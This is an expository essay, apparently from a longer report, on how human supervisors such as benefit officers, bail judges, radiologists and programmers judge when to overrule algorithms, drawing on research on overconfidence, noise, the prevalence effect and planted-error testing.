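In experiments in the 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people who said they were certain of an answer to a general-knowledge question were right only about 80% of the time.

More information can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, a patient's life story in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him. Their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while their accuracy rose from 26% to 28%. An officer who has read a long file may likewise feel more entitled to overrule the model without being any better at knowing when to do so.

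Don Moore and Paul Healy argued in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) that psychologists had been using one word for three different things:

- Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when an officer who got 14 requests right believes it was 18.
- Overplacement is thinking you did better than other people when you did not.
- Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is correct. A common test asks for a range that the person is 90% sure contains some quantity, and often fewer than half of these ranges do.

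These errors do not always occur together. Moore and Healy found that people overestimate their own scores on hard tasks but think they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their scores but think they did better than others. Their explanation is that people know little about their own performance and even less about anyone else's, so they guess near the average for both. Overprecision is the most persistent of the three errors.

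An officer deciding whether to overrule a machine has to judge whether they or the machine would handle the case better, which is a kind of placement. If Moore and Healy's result carries over to machines, officers will overrate themselves relative to the model on easy files and underrate themselves on hard ones. It may not carry over, since people have beliefs about computers that they don't have about colleagues.

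### Is the hard-easy effect real?

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. Part of the effect is a statistical artefact, though many took it for a flaw in reasoning.

Random mistakes about how hard a case is can produce the hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard cases and underconfident on easy ones. For example, an officer who sees equal numbers of clear and murky requests might be right about 80% of the clear ones and 60% of the murky ones, and know these rates, but mistake a quarter of each kind for the other. The officer's confidence would then average 65% on murky requests, where accuracy is 60%, and 75% on clear ones, where accuracy is 80%. Yet the officer has no general bias, because confidence and accuracy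 both average 70% overall. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu made this argument in 1994. In 2000, Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson reanalysed published experiments and concluded that little of the effect remained once they had allowed for such artefacts.

Overconfidence also depends on the choice of questions. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting argued in 1991 that quiz writers favour questions with surprising answers. When the researchers asked people which of two randomly chosen German cities was larger, overconfidence disappeared.

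This defends human reasoning well, but it doesn't help the officer much. When the officer says "80% sure", they are right only 75% of the time. If the model is right 78% of the time, the officer will overrule it when they should not, whether a bias or a random error made them overconfident. The point about surprising questions may even count against supervisors. Many see only cases that a model or a colleague has already picked out as odd, which are more like a quiz than a random sample.

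### Noise

Experts given the same case often reach different conclusions. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this variation "noise" in their 2021 book of the same name. At an insurance company, they had several underwriters price the same risks. Executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the errors around that average. They add up in a simple way:

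mean squared error = bias² + noise²

If two claimants are each owed £500, and one officer calculates £400 and the other £600, the officers have no bias on average, but both claimants receive the wrong amount.

An office can measure noise even if it never learns the right answers, by giving the same files to several officers, and DWP could at least do this. Whenever two officers disagree about whether a request is fraudulent, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree about 30% of files, their error rates must add up to at least 30%, so their average accuracy can't be above 85%. An office with a model that is right 90% of the time would then know that its officers should not routinely overrule the model.

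### Experts, formulas and broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with those of formulas in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). The experts formed an overall impression of a person, while the formulas combined recorded facts by a fixed rule. In about 20 studies of outcomes such as reoffending or success in training, the formula almost always did at least as well as the expert.

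William Grove and colleagues updated this comparison of experts and formulas in 2000 with a meta-analysis of 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. Experts did worse relative to formulas when they had interviewed the person, although most professionals would consider an interview their main advantage.

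Noise, or inconsistency in people's judgements, explains part of the gap in accuracy between people and formulas. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to the diagnoses that each of 29 clinicians had made from a personality test. Most of these formulas diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula weighted the test scores as its clinician did, but applied those weights the same way every time.

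Meehl also gave the best-known argument for overruling a formula. In his example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. Someone who learns this should ignore the formula, which has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data behind it.

Bayes' rule shows how strong such a fact has to be. A 90% probability that the professor will go out is odds of 9 to 1. To make him more likely to stay at home than to go out, the new fact must be more than nine times as common on the nights he stays at home as on the nights he goes out. A broken leg easily passes this test, but a cold or a wet evening probably does not. The fact also has to be new to the model. If a model flags a request because two claims share a bank account, and the officer finds that the claimants are married, that may be a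 broken leg, but not if the model already had their marital status.

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl wrote in 1989 that experts who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong corrections than right ones. There are several plausible reasons. Nearly every file contains something unusual, and people notice it whether or not it predicts anything. They seldom ask how often the same detail appears in cases that the formula gets right. Their mistakes can also stay hidden, since an officer who refuses a claimant because of an odd detail may never hear that the claimant was honest.

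### Judges who overrule a risk score

Bail judges in many US courts use a risk score to help them decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest and recommended detention for those who scored 6, about 16% of defendants. Judges overruled 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release.

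The law in this city tells judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. But a judge who detains more people will see less misconduct regardless of skill, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the judge had released the 83% with the lowest risk scores from the algorithm.

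On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better to pick their overrides at random.

Judges who overrule the algorithm well are hard to tell from the rest. They had similar experience, politics and demographics, although fewer had worked in law enforcement. They overruled the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who had similar scores and looked similar on paper. A court that monitored only how often its judges overruled the algorithm could not tell which of them were doing it well.

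The difference seems to lie in how judges use facts that the algorithm lacks. Angelova and colleagues repeated Goldberg's exercise, building a model to predict the judges' own decisions from the facts the algorithm used. The skilled judges did better than this model of themselves, which suggests that they were making good use of some facts the algorithm lacked. The less skilled judges did worse than their model. They gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors that court staff had noted in the report. They also became much more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In the researchers' survey about setting bail, the less skilled judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, and the skilled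 ones on mental health, drug use and money.

These estimates are difficult to make because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers inferred it from the most lenient judges, who release nearly everyone with a given score, and relied on the court assigning cases to judges almost at random. Without this inference, the data would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. The estimates are also too imprecise to identify which individual judges are good, so the court could not let only the best 10% overrule the algorithm.

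Concern for their own positions can also affect whether judges follow a recommendation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. A recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who follows one can share the blame if the defendant reoffends. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then went back to normal. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra caution did little for public safety.

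### Radiologists who overrule a scan reader

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed a US hospital system that introduced an AI tool to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. For each scan, the tool reports whether it found a clot, and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. Hospital records show that radiologists overrode the tool in both directions, diagnosing clots it had not reported and rejecting clots it had.

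Radiologists agreed with 97% of the tool's negative results but only 84% of its positive ones. The researchers infer that radiologists accept negative results more readily, but much of the difference arises because only about one scan in ten shows a clot. Radiologists overrode the two kinds of result about equally often. In 1.7% of all scans they rejected the tool's finding of a clot, and in 1.6% they diagnosed a clot it had not found.

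Some of the radiologists rejected half of the tool's positive results, and others accepted nearly all of them. Some of this variation is chance, because the quarter of radiologists with the fewest scans read a median of only seven each, and the tool would typically flag fewer than one of those. Female radiologists rejected 12% of positive results and male radiologists 18%. Years of experience made no clear difference.

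To see which overrides held up, the researchers looked at patients who had another scan within 30 days:

| First scan | Second scan: both find a clot | Both find no clot | Only the radiologist finds one | Only the tool finds one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 15% | 54% | 31% | not reported |
| Only the tool found a clot | 31% | 65% | not reported | 0% |

When a radiologist had rejected the tool's finding of a clot, the second scan usually supported the radiologist, although in about three cases in ten both the radiologist and the tool then found a clot. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the tool's advice, both found nothing on the second scan in just over half of cases, and in nearly a third the radiologist again saw a clot that the tool did not. As the researchers say, these overrides were more persistent, but that doesn't prove them correct,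 because a radiologist can make the same mistake twice.

A second scan is also a poor test of the first, because treatment can dissolve a clot within weeks and a new one can form. Even when the radiologist and the tool had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one on the second only 36% of the time, which doesn't mean the other 64% of those diagnoses were wrong. Only 1,375 of the 35,896 patients had a second scan, and the percentages in the table fit groups of only 48 and 26 people. So we can't tell from the records whether the overrides helped patients on the whole.

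Radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive results in the first year, but only 12% by the second. It is unclear whether they had learned that the tool was usually right or had stopped checking.

### Correcting the wrong mistakes

Experiments can use questions with known answers, which hospitals and courts lack. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American teenagers had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw a short profile of each teenager, with details such as family background and favourite subject. They could choose an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and the researchers told them that both were typically wrong by 15 to 20 percentile points. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

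People chose the model 66% of the time when they could not change its estimate, and letting them adjust it raised that by 7 percentage points. It also made them more confident in the predictions they submitted. But their adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 points.

People changed 63% of the estimates, but they did not focus on the worst ones. They adjusted 64% of the fairly accurate estimates and 60% of the worst, and their changes to the worst were smaller. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people fail as an "emergency brake".

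That is a little harsh, because participants saw only the teenagers' profiles and could not have spotted the model's largest errors. Those would have been for teenagers whose results did not fit their profiles, such as a strong student from a background where most do poorly. The experiment contained no "broken legs", Meehl's term for decisive facts that the model lacks. It is a fair test of supervisors who have only the machine's inputs, as some do. A supervisor who can telephone the claimant has a better chance of catching such errors.

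Even people who can see the right answer don't always correct a machine fully. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise marked 5 out of 10, beside a list of which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which made the mark too harsh (the fair mark was 8), and others saw only one, which made it too generous (the fair mark was 2). The researchers randomly told teachers that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI, then asked what mark they would give.

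Teachers who thought an AI had given a mark that was too harsh corrected it less than those who thought a colleague had. They ended up 1.58 marks from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.38 for the other group. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers put the effect of the AI label at 0.30 marks, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

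The researchers have only weak evidence for their explanation that harshness makes an AI seem competent. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing their own mark, and in both scenarios they rated the AI below the colleague. Whether teachers thought the mark came from an AI or a colleague also matters less than the mark itself. Even those who thought a colleague had made the mistake corrected only about half of it, although they only had to count the correct answers. A supervisor who sees an answer before working out their own may have the same trouble correcting it, whether it came from a machine or a person.

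### Seeing a machine make a mistake

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described what they called algorithm aversion. They asked people to forecast outcomes, such as how well business students would do, and to choose whether to bet on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had also seen that it was more accurate than they were.

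People seem to judge a machine's mistakes more severely than their own. If a model is wrong on one request in ten and an officer on one in five, a single bad mistake by the model is no reason to prefer the officer. But the officer will remember the model's mistake and may never have found out about their own mistakes.

The participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment showed no such aversion, since two-thirds preferred the model to an equally accurate person. They knew that the model's estimates were often far off, but they never saw it misjudge a particular teenager. Perhaps people accept a known error rate more easily than a mistake they have seen. The choice also differed, because Dietvorst's participants could bet on their own judgement, and people generally give their own opinion more weight than anyone's advice.

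A follow-up study by Dietvorst and colleagues in 2018 found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could alter its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing changes might therefore be an easy way to get staff to accept a model. But in the Swiss experiment, freedom to make changes of any size made the results worse, so an organisation that wants the model's accuracy should probably limit how far staff can change its forecasts.

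### Borrowed confidence

Supervisors also have difficulty comparing their own confidence with the machine's because seeing the machine's confidence changes theirs. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 Americans to predict from a few personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants judged 40 people alone, then 40 alongside an AI that showed its prediction and confidence, then 40 alone again. When working with the AI, they gave their own answer and confidence for each person before seeing the AI's.

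The AI was right 80% of the time and was 80% confident on average. Participants were right 64% of the time. During the second stage, their average confidence moved towards the AI's, and it stayed closer in the third stage, after the AI was removed. Their accuracy did not change. It made no significant difference whether the AI advised them, shared the decision or decided while they watched.

Most participants were already overconfident, but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its level of confidence made their calibration worse. At the start, more confident people tended to be slightly more accurate. In the later stages this relationship disappeared, and confidence no longer showed whose judgement to trust. In our earlier example, Cara would have become more like Anna. Participants who learned after each answer whether they had been right were less affected.

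The experiment had no group that worked without an AI throughout, so practice may account for some of the change. Still, the result is a problem for systems that let the person or the AI decide, whichever is more confident. Merely seeing the confidence of a calibrated AI that is right 80% of the time can lead a person who is right 64% of the time to claim 80% confidence too.

### When the person adds something

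Overruling is one part of how people and machines work together, and experiments that compare the pair with each alone measure the total effect. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 370 results from 106 experiments, all of which measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

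That average matters less for supervision than which of the two was better at the task. Pairs outperformed the person alone when the person was better, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The researchers suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at recognising when to trust it. This fits the bail study, in which the few judges who did better than the algorithm seemed to know which facts justified an override. The pattern also means that supervisors improve decisions most reliably when the machine is the weaker of the two, but organisations usually adopt a machine because they think it is the stronger.

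Most of the experiments gave people little chance to find out how good their judgement was. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies behind the review and found tentative signs that human–AI pairs did better when participants learned the outcomes of their decisions. The studies were not designed to test this, and those with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways.

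The review covers studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so nearly all of them used systems older than today's language models. Machines have since overtaken people at many more tasks. Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'* reports that two Harvard professors compared expert reviews of scholarly papers with reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus, expecting to find a good case for human reviewers. Three former journal editors compared ten pairs of reviews and preferred the AI's 87% of the time. The sample was small, and nobody tested a person working with the AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, the newer review of experiments with generative AI, people working with AI still did worse than the better of the two alone.

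## Finding errors that are rare

An officer can overrule a machine only after noticing that one of its decisions may be wrong. Suppose a machine approves 10,000 benefit requests, of which 100 are fraudulent. None are flagged, so an officer skims each file and decides whether to order a check, which would reveal any fraud. If the developer improves the machine until only 10 of the approvals are fraudulent, the officer will have to look through about 1,000 files for each fraud, instead of about 100. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, and sometimes missing a larger share is the best policy.

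### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists took up in the 1950s, distinguishes two reasons an officer might miss a fraud. The officer may be unable to tell fraudulent files from honest ones, or may find a file somewhat suspicious but want more evidence before ordering a check.

In the theory, each file leaves the officer with some level of suspicion. Fraudulent files cause more suspicion on average, but some honest files look more suspicious than some fraudulent ones. Sensitivity, or *d*′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the officer orders a check. Raising the criterion leads to fewer false alarms but more misses, while higher sensitivity allows fewer of both.

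Researchers calculate the two from the hit rate *H*, the share of targets a person flags, and the false alarm rate *F*, the share of non-targets they flag. A target is whatever the person is looking for, here a fraudulent request.

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × (z(*H*) + z(*F*))

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. An officer who flags 84% of fraudulent files and 16% of honest ones has a *d*′ of 2 and a criterion, *c*, of 0. An officer who flags 50% of fraudulent files and 2.3% of honest ones has the same sensitivity but a stricter criterion of 1.

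Real supervisors may do worse than that. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.1. They also rarely changed their own ratings, even after disagreeing with the AI's, so spotting an error did not always lead to a correction.

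### How much evidence to demand

The best criterion follows from the action threshold, which in odds is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Dividing this threshold by the prior odds gives the smallest likelihood ratio that justifies a check:

ideal criterion = (share of non-targets / share of targets) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

At a base rate of 1%, the first ratio is 99. If a wasted check were as bad as a missed fraud, the officer should order a check only when the file's contents are more than 99 times as common among fraudulent requests as among honest ones. With the costs used earlier for benefit advances (£30 for a wasted check and £540 for a missed fraud), a missed fraud is 18 times as bad as a wasted check, so the threshold falls to 5.5.

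The table shows the results for an officer with a *d*′ of 2 who reviews the 10,000 approvals and always uses the ideal criterion.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Likelihood ratio needed | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 99 | 10 | 90 | 5 |
| 18 times | 5.5 | 56 | 44 | 317 |
| 99 times | 1 | 84 | 16 | 1,571 |

A high miss rate alone does not show that a supervisor is reasoning badly. The officer in the first row misses 90% of the frauds, but is right to do so if misses and false alarms are equally costly, because the criterion in the last row would catch only 74 more frauds and cause 1,566 more false alarms. If a miss is 18 times as costly as a false alarm, an officer who still demands a likelihood ratio of 99 loses the department about £15,600 more than necessary.

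A better machine makes the officer's work less productive. If only 10 of the 10,000 approvals are fraudulent, the same officer with the same costs should require a likelihood ratio of 55.5, and will catch 16% of the frauds instead of 56%. The gain from reviewing a file, before subtracting the officer's pay, falls from about £2 to about 5p. To catch most of the remaining errors at a reasonable cost, the office would have to raise the officer's sensitivity, for example by showing the officer bank records that the machine did not use.

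### What people do when targets are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that they missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Later experiments have found this pattern, called the prevalence effect, with road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found it in professionals too.

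How often each kind of target appears also matters. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 forbidden items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. A machine that is wrong in 1% of its decisions may likewise make dozens of different kinds of mistake, some of which an officer will hardly ever see.

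Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* to find out whether rarity changes sensitivity or the criterion. Each comparison was between a condition with targets in 1% to 30% of trials and one with targets in about half. People used a much stricter criterion when targets were rare, by 1.80 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but their sensitivity did not change reliably. Smaller studies found larger effects, which may mean that studies with weaker results went unpublished, so 1.80 is probably too high. The researchers also left out more than half of the eligible comparisons because they lacked the data.

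When targets become rare and the consequences of each error stay the same, the formula gives a stricter criterion. Suppose that Wolfe's participants had also raised false alarms on 7% of the images without a target in the 50% condition. If misses and false alarms were equally harmful, an ideal searcher of the same ability would then miss about 53% of targets at a prevalence of 1%, well above the 30% that people missed. But a missed bomb or tumour does far more harm than a second look. People do respond to the consequences of errors, but perhaps not enough. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when those targets earned a larger reward, but that prevalence had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

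People may also stop looking too early. Caruso and colleagues describe a theory with two thresholds, one for how much an item must look like a target and one for how long to search before giving up. An officer with a long file could therefore miss a fraud by giving up before reaching the suspicious page.

Feedback makes the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues found a stricter criterion in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people come to expect nothing. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead widen their idea of what counts as a target as targets become rare. Supervisors who seldom learn whether they were right may therefore suffer less from the prevalence effect than people in the laboratory, although they also have less chance to learn from their mistakes.

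Many attempts to help people detect rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes efforts to slow people down, pair them up or give them several targets to find. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

### When a majority vote makes things worse

Asking several people to judge each case is a common protection against individual mistakes. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, show that this protection can fail when targets are rare. They reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. Before each block of images, the students learned what share was cancerous. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average.

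The researchers then drew seven students' answers at random for each image and took the majority. Voting reduced misses at other prevalence levels, but at 10% it increased them. The reason is easiest to see with three people who each recognise a cancerous cell with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right, with probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Voting is therefore worse than asking one person when:

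*p* > *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

Dividing by *p* and rearranging gives:

(1 − 2*p*)(1 − *p*) > 0

If people make errors independently, a majority vote of three misses fewer cancerous cells than one person does, as long as each person misses less than half of them. If each misses 30%, a vote of three misses 22%. If each misses 51.1%, a vote of three misses 51.6% and a vote of seven misses 52.4%. That is only slightly worse, but a hospital that pays seven people to examine each image would expect a large improvement. In practice, some images are harder than others, so voting reduces errors on images that most people get right and increases them on images that most people get wrong.

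### Changing the feedback and correcting the answers

Epping and colleagues tested remedies in a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for cash prizes by labelling medical images. One third of the images were test images with known answers. Users learned whether they had judged these correctly, and only these counted towards the prizes. Users got no feedback on the other images, 20% of which showed cancerous cells.

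The researchers varied the share of cancerous cells among the test images (20% or 50%) and whether users answered yes or no or gave a probability on a slider. When 20% of the test images showed cancerous cells, users missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. At 50%, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms. They seem to have based their expectations partly on the test images, although the other images had not changed.

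Asking people for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers hardly changed how often individuals missed cancerous cells, but it reduced misses when the researchers combined nine people's answers. When 20% of the test images were cancerous, combined yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and averaged probabilities missed far fewer. Averaging counts an answer of 45% as almost half a vote for cancer, whereas a "no" counts as zero.

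The researchers also recalibrated the probabilities, using the test images to estimate how far people's answers were from the truth. For a stated probability *p*, the corrected odds are:

corrected odds = e^β × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^α

This resembles Grether's rule. The exponent α makes all the estimates more or less extreme, and β moves them all up or down.

Correcting each person's answers separately increased misses. In the group whose test images were 20% cancerous, the individual miss rate rose to about 58%, while the false alarm rate fell to about 3%. Epping and colleagues suggest that each person had judged too few test images for a stable correction. The cut-off probably also contributed, because the researchers counted an image as cancerous only if its probability of cancer was above 50%. That threshold is right when misses and false alarms are equally bad. A well-calibrated person who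 expects one image in five to be cancerous will rarely go above 50% without strong evidence.

The average of nine corrected estimates was still too low. In one example, about 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were cancerous. If several people have separate reasons for suspicion, their combined evidence justifies a higher estimate than their average. When the researchers recalibrated the averages as well, misses fell to about 9% and false alarms stayed at about 3%.

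This is a large improvement, but it comes from one task with a clear right answer. An office would need several officers to judge the same file, and enough investigated cases to estimate the correction. Organisations also use people's judgements to train machines, so uncorrected errors can carry over to them. Models trained on the yes-or-no labels that missed 28% of cancerous cells missed 24% themselves.

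### Fading attention and reduced checking

People also miss errors because their attention declines over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They caught about 85% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 75% after that. The jumps were no rarer later on, so rarity cannot explain the decline. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies that found people could not maintain effective attention for hours.

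The signals in such experiments disappear if nobody notices them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that an X-ray, by contrast, stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. The prevalence effect occurs even though the image stays visible.

The two problems may still be related. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. This can be consistent with the finding that rarity mainly affects the criterion. Someone who answers "nothing there" without really looking will miss targets but raise no false alarms, so the calculation gives much the same result as it would for a strict criterion.

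Complacency means checking an automated system less than one should and so missing its failures. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to do two tasks by hand while an automated system watched engine gauges for them. People whose system had constant reliability noticed about a third of its failures, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability noticed about four-fifths. When monitoring the system was their only task, people noticed nearly all the failures, so complacency seems to depend on having something else to do. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes another experiment in which people detected more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

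Checking less is not always complacent. At 5p a file, the officer in the earlier example should probably stop reading most of the files. To call someone complacent, a manager needs to know how much checking would have been worthwhile, and a single missed error can't show that.

An office can often tell from its records why officers miss errors. If they miss more as a shift goes on, they may need breaks or shorter shifts. If they approve files without opening them, the office should look at their targets and their other work. Officers who read the files but still approve ones with clear signs of fraud early in a shift are more likely to be requiring too much evidence before they flag a file.

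### Mistakes that pass the tests

A programmer who supervises a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software by itself, usually sees a finished program and a message that the program passed its tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 programmers two rounds of three short Python tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a defect that made the tests fail, and one with a silent defect that the tests did not catch. The researchers had warned all the programmers that the tests covered only basic functions.

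The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they missed the defect. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so it gave little indication of whether a program was right.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, the programmers checked the agent's work beyond running the required tests, but often not in a way that could reveal the defect. One program was supposed to calculate a customer's balance but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 tasks the programmers produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in five of those they failed to recognise what it meant.

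Rarity cannot explain these misses, since two-thirds of the agent's programs had some defect. In signal detection terms, the main problem was low sensitivity. A programmer who never tests a refund has no evidence of the defect, and a more lenient criterion would only make them doubt more correct programs. In the second round, after seeing how their first three programs had done, participants fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks revealed the defect.

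An obvious failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. These samples are very small, with the 24 tasks coming from 12 people and the 11 from six. Two more successes among the 11 would have raised the rate from 9% to 27%. Success rates also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. The difference between the two groups of defects remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive. Overall, programmers caught about 40% of silent defects both before and after the visible failure.

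### Planting errors on purpose

Airports test their screeners with threat image projection, in which a computer adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener then gets feedback on whether they found it. At many airports, under EU rules, screeners who find too few of these images must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). A benefits office could test its officers the same way by adding past frauds to the approvals they review.

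An office can plant errors to measure its hit rate, which is hard to measure otherwise when real errors are rare. At the European airport in this study, screeners found 88% of the planted threats. But a screener can have a high hit rate either by being perceptive or by stopping nearly every bag, so to estimate sensitivity the airport also needs to know how often each screener stops harmless bags.

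The planted threats may also look different from real ones. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the planted images, they judged 34% to be unrealistic in some way, after correction for the extra missed threats included in the sample. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for these signs instead of for weapons. But they found 88% of the planted threats overall, so even if they found every unrealistic one, they must also have found about 82% of the rest. A more serious limitation is that the computer can only plant threats that somebody has already thought of.

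Planting errors changes behaviour as well as measuring it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. The task had 250 ordinary trials, only 10% of which contained a T, and the researchers added 50 trials with feedback. For some students, the added trials all contained a T and were spread throughout the task. Other students got them in a single burst, and half contained a T. Both methods improved detection in the ordinary trials.

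In a second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were Ts, students became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment explained this result by showing that, when most planted targets were of one kind, people looked first at items that resembled it but did not examine more items in total. An officer who keeps meeting planted cases of identity fraud may therefore get better at spotting it but no better at spotting undeclared income.

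It is less clear whether planted errors raise sensitivity. Becker and colleagues found more hits without more false alarms, but false alarms were so rare that a small increase would have been hard to detect. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, used planted targets to raise the prevalence in simulated breast screening from 4% to 44%. They compared one observer who saw planted targets with a pair who did not. A third person reviewed the pair's disagreements. In the more realistic experiment, planting increased both hits and false alarms but left sensitivity about the same. Only 14 people served as first observers in each experiment, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. A more lenient criterion is still useful if misses are serious and people have been too strict, as long as the extra false alarms do not lead colleagues to ignore warnings.

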